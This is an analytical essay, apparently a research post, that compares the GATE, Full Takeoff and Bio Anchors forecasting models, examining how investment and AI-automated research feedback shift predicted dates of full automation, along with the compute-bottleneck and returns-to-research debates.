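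At GATE's starting point, for example, the world has 10²⁸ FLOP a year available for AI and spends $200 billion on chips, which adds about 130% to capacity. According to the launch article, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, or $11 trillion. That is 55 times as much money, but it would buy only 3.4 times as many chips, adding about 430% to capacity. With 30% of chips wearing out each year, capacity would grow by 0.7 OOMs in the first year instead of 0.3.

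The adjustment cost therefore restrains GATE much more than the planner's caution does. Its parameter values are largely judgement. Epoch AI derived the speed at which costs become significant from the time it takes to build a fab, which a study of 635 projects put at roughly two years. It set the exponent to 4, compared with 2 for ordinary industry, because chip supply chains are harder to expand.

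GATE also makes chips more expensive during an investment boom instead of delaying their delivery. Chips ordered at 100 times the normal price arrive at once, whereas a real fab started this year can't produce chips this year, no matter how much anyone spends. The benefits of a boom therefore come too early in the model. A two-year wait for chips would matter in a forecast that reaches full automation in about a decade.

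Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the opposite concern in comments that Epoch AI published. Greenblatt thought GATE modelled earning money from automation and investing it in fabs better than earlier work had, but that capable AI might also change how quickly people can build fabs. GATE's adjustment cost follows the same formula however capable AI becomes. The resulting error grows towards the end of a run, whereas the error from missing construction delays is largest at the start.

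In GATE, the planner can move existing chips from other uses to training at no extra cost. Total capacity is about 200 times the size of the largest training run, so this could add around 2 OOMs to training almost immediately. The Full Takeoff Model includes the same one-time gain, but there it arrives gradually. GATE also caps total computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year because chips give off heat. That cap is 10 OOMs above the starting capacity, so it has practically no effect on the date of full automation.

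### The 2034 date

The most quoted date from GATE, artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median parameters, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) update. The main text of Epoch AI's own paper does not give a year for full automation. The launch article says only that, even on conservative assumptions, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

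The date fits the default values. If moving chips to training supplies 2 of the 8.3 OOMs, then more chips, better chips and better algorithms have to supply the other 6.3. Over the nine years from 2025 to 2034, that is 0.7 OOMs a year. Algorithms initially improve by 0.23 OOMs a year and chips by about 0.12, so buying more chips would need to add roughly 0.35 OOMs a year, which is close to the starting rate. The planner's much larger budget could sustain that rate as the stock of chips grows and the two kinds of research approach their limits.

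GATE's date of 2034 is 18 years earlier than Bio Anchors' 2052, although both models start from nearly the same training requirement. Investment feedback explains only part of the difference. GATE's algorithms initially improve about twice as fast, and its inference adjustment lowers the training run needed by 2.5 OOMs. But GATE's milestone is harder to reach than transformative AI, because AI must automate every economically useful task, including physical work. The model does not require anyone to build robots, which makes this milestone easier to reach than it sounds.

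Epoch AI says in the documentation that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts that follow from the chosen assumptions and do not represent Epoch AI's own views about the future. It considers the model useful for broad patterns and its numbers much less reliable. The computer may also fail to find the best plan. In its guide to the playground, an online version of the model, Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result persists. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) still listed calibration with real-world data as future work. The 2034 date is therefore an example of what happens under extremely high investment and should be given little weight as a prediction.

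### Whether AI does research in GATE

In GATE's equations, the rate of research progress depends only on the current level of technology and the amount of money spent. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 90%, a research budget of $1 trillion still buys the same rate of progress at any given level of technology. The Full Takeoff Model instead divides research into tasks and lets AI take them over. The AI Futures Project groups the two together as models of how automating AI research shortens timelines, which describes the Full Takeoff Model well but does not match GATE's equations.

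The paper suggests that users can change λ to represent more or less automated research. But λ is a constant set before the run, so it can't rise as AI improves. A footnote on the wider economy also states that this version of GATE "does not allow for the AI automation of research".

In one sense, AI does contribute to research in GATE. Research money is a share of world output, and digital workers produce part of that output, so one could say that AI does research to the same extent that it does everything else. But then research can only speed up if the whole economy does. Potlogea and Ho confirm this when they discuss a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without needing more chips or a larger economy. They write that the economy in GATE would have to grow by more than 1,000% for algorithms to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year.

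GATE therefore tests investment feedback but not research feedback. Greenblatt found it hard to tell from the paper how the model handled AI that becomes better and faster at research, but its assumptions seemed to amount to ignoring superhuman performance, which Greenblatt considered a fatal flaw. This is a serious objection if GATE is used to forecast the most likely date, but leaving out automated research is an advantage when measuring the effect of investment alone, because it keeps the two feedback loops separate.

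### Making investors more cautious

GATE has three optional add-ons that make its default run less extreme.

The research wedge represents benefits of research that go to someone other than the company paying for it. With a wedge of 10, the planner plans as if only a tenth of each research dollar counted. Potlogea and Ho found that this barely changes investment in the first year, because at the default λ, dividing research spending by 10 lowers its effect on progress by only 28%. The wedge also does not apply to chip purchases. It is therefore a weak test of the idea that AI companies cannot capture enough value to justify their spending, since the same problem could affect their chips and data centres too.

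Investor uncertainty has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it eventually automating all of them. Together with the wedge, this lowered AI investment in the first year from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion.

This add-on is the closest GATE comes to wake-up. Once AI passes 30%, the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible and revises the plan. But before wake-up, spending in the Full Takeoff Model follows past trends, while GATE's uncertain planner already spends about 50 times the starting amount. Full automation also always turns out to be possible in Potlogea and Ho's version, so the planner's doubts can delay investment but never prove correct.

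The labour add-on stops people from changing jobs when AI takes over their tasks. In the earlier example with half of all tasks automated, output could at most double instead of tripling, because nobody moves to the tasks that limit output. This lowers the output available for investment, but it has no direct effect on how much compute AI needs.

With all three add-ons, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. In the default run, growth may already exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30%. Potlogea and Ho conclude that these frictions don't prevent very fast growth, since growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation. They do not say how many years the add-ons delay full automation, which we would need to know to judge their effect on timelines.

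### The missing comparison

The fixed-input test for GATE would be a run with investment set in advance, which Epoch AI does not appear to have published. The add-ons cannot replace this test, because the planner still chooses investment when all of them are switched on.

Such a run should take little new work. When the research wedge is on, the program first calculates a plan using the planner's mistaken beliefs, then simulates the economy with that plan held fixed. A user with access to the code could supply a different plan in the second step, such as AI spending that continues to grow at its past rate.

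There are two useful versions. Keeping the share of output invested in AI on a fixed path would remove the effect of investors' expectations, but AI progress would still increase investment by making the economy larger. Keeping the dollar amount invested on a fixed path would remove both effects. The difference between the two arrival dates would show how much economic growth matters by itself. If the Full Takeoff Model is a guide, that difference is probably small, and nearly all of the time saved in GATE probably comes from the initial jump in investment.

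## Letting AI speed up AI research

In the Full Takeoff Model, unlike in GATE, AI takes over research tasks as it becomes able to do them, so the same researchers and budget achieve more as effective compute grows.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, formulas that calculate output from labour, capital and compute. One is for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. In each time step, the model:

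- multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run
- works out from this what share of research tasks AI can do
- combines the work of people, AI and equipment into a total research input
- converts that input into better software and more FLOP per dollar, which raise effective compute in the next step.

The strength of the feedback depends on how early AI can do useful research, how much the tasks left to humans slow that research, and how much progress the extra research produces.

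### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The ratio between the two, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, though Davidson finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. For a given requirement for all cognitive tasks, a wider gap means AI starts to help earlier.

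The model fills in the rest of the curve from these two points. AI can do half of all tasks at about 10³³·⁷ FLOP and 5% at about 10³⁰·⁶. The spacing below 20% depends on the size of the gap between the two points. If a modeller raises the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the requirement for 20% at 10³², the requirement for 5% falls to about 10²⁹·⁵, even though the modeller has learned nothing about the easy tasks.

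Davidson's evidence for the size of the gap is indirect:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A training run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP would probably not be enough for 20% of tasks | Under 9 OOMs |
| Progress of language models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and two jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 OOMs |
| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, extrapolating from small differences between people | 1 to 2 OOMs |
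| Horizon length | Training on tasks that take seconds may be enough for 20%, while the rest may need tasks that take months | Over 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Companies may need AI that can do nearly the whole job before it is worth reorganising the work | Smaller than otherwise |

None of this evidence is strong. The brain-size estimate treats ability as a single scale, so it misses AI that is excellent at some tasks and very poor at others, and that unevenness makes early partial automation possible. The horizon estimate depends on the same quantity that nobody could measure for Bio Anchors. Four OOMs is a compromise between arguments for a much smaller gap and arguments for a larger one.

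Recent figures from Anthropic offer a partial check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI did 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human oversight, up from 1% in March. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even allowing for tenfold growth since then and a thousandfold gain from better algorithms since 2020, effective compute would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 2 OOMs short of Davidson's 10³². Anthropic's measure differs from Davidson's, and the Full Takeoff Model already assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Still, AI seems to have become useful for research at a lower level of effective compute than Davidson's best guess implies.

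### From research to progress

The model's research equation is a standard one from growth economics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research input and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling research input less than doubles the pace of improvement, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each percentage improvement takes more research than the last. GATE uses the same equation with a ceiling, and writes φ for β.

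Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous. Research drives progress, but growth slows if the amount of research stays constant. If research input grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative research produces λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is called the returns to research, or r.

Davidson fitted the equation to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

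The software figure is the less certain of the two. Most measurements in particular fields show algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson followed Bio Anchors in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter here. Halving that doubling time to 1.25 years, with the same spending history, would double the fitted returns from 1.25 to 2.5.

The equation also implies that a single boost from AI speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose software is improving by 31% a year when AI doubles the research input and then gets no better. Ignoring duplication, software at first improves by 62% a year. After three years the rate is down to 41%, because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner, and it eventually returns to 31%. Software ends up about 2.4 times as efficient as it would have been without the boost. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep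 adding to the research input, either by taking over more tasks or by doing more work on the ones it already does.

### How the remaining tasks hold back the total

The Full Takeoff Model combines research tasks with the same formula that GATE uses for labour:

research input = (average of wᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.5

Here wᵢ is the amount of work that goes into task i. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the other half, which now gets twice as much human work. If AI does as much work on its half, total research input doubles. Even unlimited AI would raise it only by another factor of four, because people still have to do the other half.

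If AI automates a share x of the tasks, research input rises by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ). When ρ is −0.5, the upper limit is 1/(1−x)³.

| Share of tasks automated | AI only keeps pace with humans | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Davidson based ρ on what he calls weakly relevant evidence from other parts of the economy. Tadepalli uses GATE's value, which makes the remaining tasks a slightly tighter constraint and lowers the upper limits to about 1.8, 5.9 and 35. The choice of ρ makes little difference at 20% automation but a large one at 75%.

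Whether research input comes close to the upper limit depends on how many copies of the AI a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even the low end is hundreds of times the human workforce of a leading AI company. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide for tasks that AI can do well.

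In the full model, though not in the table, machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would make hardware research about 100 times faster if the amount of equipment stayed the same. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of equipment.

The model also assumes that AI needs slightly less training to automate research than to automate the rest of the economy. By the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might be able to do 40% of those in AI research. Research input would then be 1.7 to 4.6 times as high as without AI, so the feedback would be well under way when the crossing starts.

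### Twelve years or five

Davidson first estimated that crossing the 4-OOM gap without help from AI would take eight years. The Full Takeoff Model includes more obstacles to human investment, and its best-guess scenario gives about 12 years. When AI can automate research and the production of goods and services, the crossing takes about five years. Davidson puts the typical speed-up across the simulations at a factor of about 2.5.

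A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. If the automated share of research, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% over the gap, and progress speeds up by the minimum factor of 1/(1−x), each step takes 1−x times as long as it would without AI. The average of 1−x over the gap is 0.4, and 40% of 12 years is a little under five. The close match is partly luck. The calculation makes the gap too short by ignoring that ideas get harder to find and by speeding up spending along with research, but it also makes the gap too long by leaving out the extra gains from running huge numbers of AIs.

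The speed-up includes the small effect of faster economic growth on investment, but most of the seven years saved must come from research.

The acceleration is far from even. To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. The median doubling times were:

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
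| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Five years before the end, research is only slightly faster than it was five years earlier. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years, so the arrival date changes less than one might expect from the final speeds.

In these runs, the median crossing takes 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is shorter than five years partly because the sampled gaps are smaller, at 3.3 OOMs. Davidson threw out combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which removed many of the wide gaps. Comparing 12 years with five therefore shows the effect of automation better than comparing 12 with 2.9.

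### Ideas get harder to find

One objection is that diminishing returns could cancel out the extra research. AI would make the easiest improvements first, and later ones would take more work than even a growing number of AIs could supply.

This objection is strongest against a software intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed in that scenario. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to software efficiency. Replacing R with A in the research equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

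Davidson's 1.25 is just above that line, and later estimates fall on both sides of it. The published central estimates Tadepalli lists run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Most of these measure how much training compute better algorithms save, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, for which Tadepalli estimates 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

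Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments.

The historical estimates may also be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that software and training compute grew together, so some gains credited to software may have required the extra compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

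A different calculation suggests that the loop cannot yet sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate from engineers' reports that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though this effect seems to be growing.

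In a timeline model, though, AI can shorten the crossing even if r does not exceed 1. Chips and research budgets grow throughout the crossing in the Full Takeoff Model, and AI multiplies the effect of that growth. If r is 0.8, a boost from AI fades faster than it does at 1.25, but it still brings later progress forward. Low returns also slow down the version of the model without AI help, so they change the ratio between the two crossing times less than they change either time. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to expect AI to save less than seven years, but not a good reason to expect it to save no time at all.

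### Many researchers working at once

The research equation turns a large increase in research input into a smaller research uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of research. How much smaller depends on λ, and models disagree about λ by a factor of ten. If AI raises research input eightfold, as in the table's upper limit for 50% automation, the immediate uplift is:

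| Value of λ | Where it comes from | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | GATE's default | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | Full Takeoff Model's default | 4.3 |
| 1.4 | Chan and colleagues' average for three fields of AI | 18 |

The highest value implies that researchers become more productive when more of them work at the same time. That is possible, but the value more likely reflects poor data. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers to measure research input. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision.

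Ho and Whitfill's deeper objection is that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so a thousandfold increase in research input is far outside anything they have tested.

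But AI can speed up research without causing more duplicated work, for example by making each existing researcher twice as fast. It could also be better at research than the people it replaces. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) describes a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that λ understates the effect of better researchers, because it only describes the effect of having more of them.

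Davidson's analysis ranks λ third among the inputs that affect the length of the crossing, after the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. GATE's value for λ would make research feedback weak even with plenty of AI researchers. Nobody has measured λ well enough to rule that value out.

### Experiments need compute

The most serious objection is that however many ideas AI researchers have, they need computing power to find out which ones work. If experiments use most of the available chips and nothing can replace the chips, extra researchers are of little use.

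Davidson's 2025 post works out how tight this constraint could be by combining compute and cognitive work with the same formula as for tasks, giving them equal weight. If compute stays fixed and cognitive work becomes unlimited, research can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 102 |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up in AI research to sixfold, however many researchers were added. Davidson thinks this limit is implausibly low, because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. He prefers a range of −0.2 to 0, in which limited compute hardly matters until cognitive work has grown by about five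 orders of magnitude.

A reader commenting on the post also objects that the formula measures the maximum speedup relative to today's mix of researchers and chips. Applied to a world with today's chips and one slow researcher, it would imply that billions of brilliant researchers could make progress only a few times faster, which is absurd. The formula can therefore give a believable limit only if today's mix happens to be well balanced, but AI companies' compute has grown much faster than their staff.

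The main attempt to measure ρ for AI research is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Whitfill and Wu (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute. A large shift would suggest that the two can easily replace each other. They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1−ρ). A shortage of compute sets a hard limit on progress only if this elasticity is below 1.

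The answer depended on the input used. With raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily make up for a lack of compute. The second version instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. Training runs had grown so much that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

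Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and they had only 27 observations. They also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

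The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative about large models. If they are, better algorithms help in two ways, because the same chips can run both more AI researchers and more experiments. If only experiments near the size of the largest run are informative, better algorithms don't increase their number, because companies use the compute they save to train larger models. Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test.

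Evidence from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. In their middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, multiplying cognitive work by some factor with compute fixed multiplies research input by only the cube root of that factor. All their estimates of r then fall by two-thirds, to below 1. For the earlier table, this means that automating half of the cognitive tasks would multiply research input by 1.3 to 2, instead of 2 to 8.

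That would cut the time saved considerably, but the problem is smaller for a timeline model. The debate about a software intelligence explosion assumes fixed compute, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model the supply of chips grows throughout the crossing. The model also already includes compute for experiments as a limited input, though the available data cannot show whether Davidson made that limit tight enough.

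### Delays in putting AI to work

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it is ready and that the people it replaces move to other research tasks at once. If nobody moved, automating half the tasks would raise research input by a factor of 1 to 4 instead of 2 to 8. Davidson thinks the second assumption matters less when AI takes over parts of jobs, because people spend more time on the rest.

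Davidson expects short delays in AI research because companies can use AI internally without persuading customers and with fewer regulations. The speed of adoption in 2026 supports this. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% took five months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Davidson still expects slow adoption, slow reallocation of staff and the work of gathering data to make the crossing take about 30% longer than the simulations suggest, which would turn five years into six and a half.

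Training time is harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. A year before full automation in the median simulation, software efficiency doubles about every ten weeks, faster than a company could train a new model. Companies can improve an existing model with further training, but it is unclear by how much.

This matters because, at the median rates for that point, software and hardware together would add about 2.5 OOMs in the last year, more than half of a 4-OOM gap. If software could double no faster than every six months, covering those 2.5 OOMs would take about seven months longer. If FLOP per dollar also could not double faster than every 1.2 years, because factories have to make the new chips, it would take nearly two years longer.

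## Changing the structure while keeping the requirement

Comparing Bio Anchors with the Full Takeoff Model is the closest thing to a controlled test of feedback, because Davidson kept Cotra's training requirement almost unchanged. In each of 10,000 simulations, he drew a requirement from the Bio Anchors distribution. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years before the Bio Anchors median of 2053.

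The two forecasts hardly differ in the near term. Bio Anchors gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and the Full Takeoff Model reaches 10% at almost the same time. They differ much more later on, with Bio Anchors taking until 2100 to reach 78% and the Full Takeoff Model reaching 80% by 2070. This fits the earlier point that feedback shortens long timelines more than short ones.

### Three requirements in two models

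Davidson also compared the models at three fixed requirements:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Davidson's shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 |

The last row contains a mistake, because 2050 is 12 years before 2062, not 8. The date of 2062 is probably right. Once spending in Bio Anchors reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, effective compute grows by about 0.25 OOMs a year, so three more OOMs should take about 12 years, which matches the gap between 2050 and 2062. Either the Full Takeoff Model's date should be 2054 or the shift should be 12 years, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

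Davidson raised the requirement and widened the gap together from row to row, so the growing shift does not show the effect of the higher requirement alone. Some of the shift comes from the wider gap, which gives AI more time to help.

The two date columns also refer to different milestones. The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, and the Full Takeoff Model's are for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which is harder. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's edition, the comparison assumes that the harder milestone takes 1 OOM more effective compute, so the true shift is larger than the table shows. The Bio Anchors dates move by 7 years over the first three OOMs and by 12 over the next three, or about two to four years per OOM. On the same milestone, the middle row would therefore show a shift of roughly eight to ten years instead of six.

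### Where the years come from

Davidson names two main reasons why the Full Takeoff Model gives earlier dates. First, AI systems that fall short of full automation speed up research on software and hardware, and they make the economy larger, which increases spending on chips. This moves the date about six years earlier. Second, the share of world output spent on the largest training run grows faster, which moves the date about two more years earlier.

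These add up to eight years, but the shift in the middle row is only six. Davidson says other parts of the model push the date back, but does not say by how much. These may include the stricter milestone and the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, which Bio Anchors leaves out.

The six years come from feedback, mostly research feedback. The two years are harder to classify. In Bio Anchors, the cost of the largest training run grows by 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion, while in the Full Takeoff Model it can keep rising quickly to roughly $1 trillion. AI progress triggers wake-up, so this is formally investment feedback. But Davidson chose the growth rate and the ceiling, and a Bio Anchors user could enter a similar spending curve. The higher ceiling adds at most 0.7 OOMs, equal to a little under two years at the 0.39 OOMs a year that Bio Anchors assumes before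 spending levels off. A strict test of structure would give both models the same ceiling.

Like GATE, the Full Takeoff Model lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power when the AI runs. For example, OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson expected developers to have plenty of computing power for this because, on his best guesses, anyone with enough for the training run for full automation could also run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting AI.

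Suppose a developer stops training at 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement, but has enough chips to run 100 billion copies of the full-sized AI. If the smaller AI needs 100 times as much computation to do the same work, the developer still gets the output of a billion full-sized copies. Davidson thought that using more computation to run the AI could reduce the necessary training run by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Including this tradeoff brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

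The developer would save just as much computation on training if AI had earned no money and helped with no research, so this trade is not a feedback loop. A threshold-crossing model can represent it as a lower requirement, and Bio Anchors would then give earlier dates too. The trade contributes to the move from 2053 to 2043, so *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* oversimplifies when it attributes the whole move to recursive self-improvement. Davidson's figures suggest that research feedback and the extra economic growth account for about six years of the move. The rest is the net effect of the other changes, which partly cancel out.

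### How much of the requirement stayed the same

Davidson made two changes to the requirement distribution before using it in the simulations. He raised the whole distribution by one order of magnitude to account for the stricter milestone, which makes the predicted arrival of AI later. He also cut the probability that the requirement is higher than even the evolution anchor from 10% to 4%, which makes the predicted arrival earlier.

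A rough calculation suggests that the two changes together delay the median by up to about two years. The extra OOM adds two to four years, as in the table. Redistributing the six percentage points among the other anchors in proportion to their weights raises the chance of transformative AI by 2050 in Bio Anchors from 47% to 50%, which moves its median from 2052 to 2050. These changes therefore cannot explain why the Full Takeoff Model's median is ten years earlier. They matter more for the late part of the distribution, where six percentage points can shift the date by decades.

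The requirement also affects other inputs in the simulations. When a combination of inputs was implausible, Davidson redrew everything except the requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted its distribution for the absence of transformative AI and redrawing it would have counted that evidence twice. As a result, low requirements usually came with narrow gaps, which left AI less time to help. The requirement therefore determines how much progress is needed and also affects how much of that progress AI can speed up.

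### Switching automation off

A cleaner test keeps the same model and removes only the help from AI. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study, Davidson ran five scenarios with and without the speed-up from AI automation. The figures are the years it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them:

| Scenario | Without AI's help | With AI's help | Years saved |
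|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 16.5 | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 14.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 63.6 | 15.7 | 47.9 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 46.5 | 27.0 | 19.5 |

"Aggressive" here means inputs that make the crossing faster, and "conservative" means inputs that make it slower.

In the medium best-guess scenario, automation saves nine years. The crossing takes 14 years without automation in the full report, compared with 12 in Davidson's summary, so the saving is larger than the seven years calculated earlier. Both runs use the same requirement, milestone and human investment, so the nine-year saving is better evidence of the structure's effect than the ten-year difference between the medians.

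It also helps explain why Davidson found a smaller shift when comparing the model with Bio Anchors. Adding nine years to the best-guess date of 2044 gives 2053, whereas Bio Anchors gives 2050 in the same row of the earlier table. If AI gave no help, the Full Takeoff Model would be about three years slower than Bio Anchors, so feedback has to make up those three years before the model can produce an earlier date than Bio Anchors does.

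The same change to the model saves six months with one set of inputs and nearly 48 years with another. Davidson summarises the speed-up as about 2.5-fold, but the individual results run from 1.7-fold to 4.5-fold. In the short-timelines scenario, the speed-up falls from 4.5-fold to twofold if the crossing starts when AI can automate 20% of AI research instead of 20% of the economy.

These runs measure only the crossing. AI that can do 10% of tasks already helps a little, so automation may also make the crossing start earlier. The arrival date should therefore move earlier by at least the amounts in the table.

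Epoch AI's test set the gap to 1, which delayed full automation by 13 years, from 2040 to 2053. This probably removes investment feedback as well as research feedback. At a gap of 1, low levels of automation have the same requirement as full automation, so wake-up comes too late for the extra money to help. The 13 years are therefore best read as the combined effect of research and investment feedback, and the nine years as the effect of automation alone. The two tests may also have used different settings, so the four-year difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect of investment feedback.

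### Several dates for the same model

Forecasters cite at least five dates for the Full Takeoff Model:

| Full automation | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|
| 2034 | Median of the simulations with a typical requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
| 2040 | A single run with Epoch AI's default settings |
| 2043 | Median of the simulations with the Bio Anchors distribution |
| 2044 | A single run with a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs |
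| 2045 | Median of another set of simulations |

The 2034 date shows how much the requirement matters. Lowering its median by 5 OOMs brought the arrival date forward by almost ten years, about as much as moving from Bio Anchors to the Full Takeoff Model did.

The difference between 2040 and 2044 is probably due to thinking time. Davidson does not list it among the main reasons for the shifts in the comparison with Bio Anchors, and says elsewhere that it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. That would move 2044 to 2039, close to the default run.

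The 2045 figure is in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, where the median crossing takes 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Neither source explains the difference, but the model was still changing when Davidson's report came out. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the online version, noted that work on the model was continuing. The website also has separate pages for the main simulations, the simulations with a lower requirement and the comparison of scenarios, so different dates can be correctly quoted from it.

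The date used for Bio Anchors also matters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, uses the rounded 2050. Subtracting 2045 from 2050 suggests that feedback saves five years, while subtracting 2040 from 2053 suggests that it saves 13. Much of that difference comes from mixing single runs with medians and including thinking time in only some of the dates.

### Why the saving has a limit

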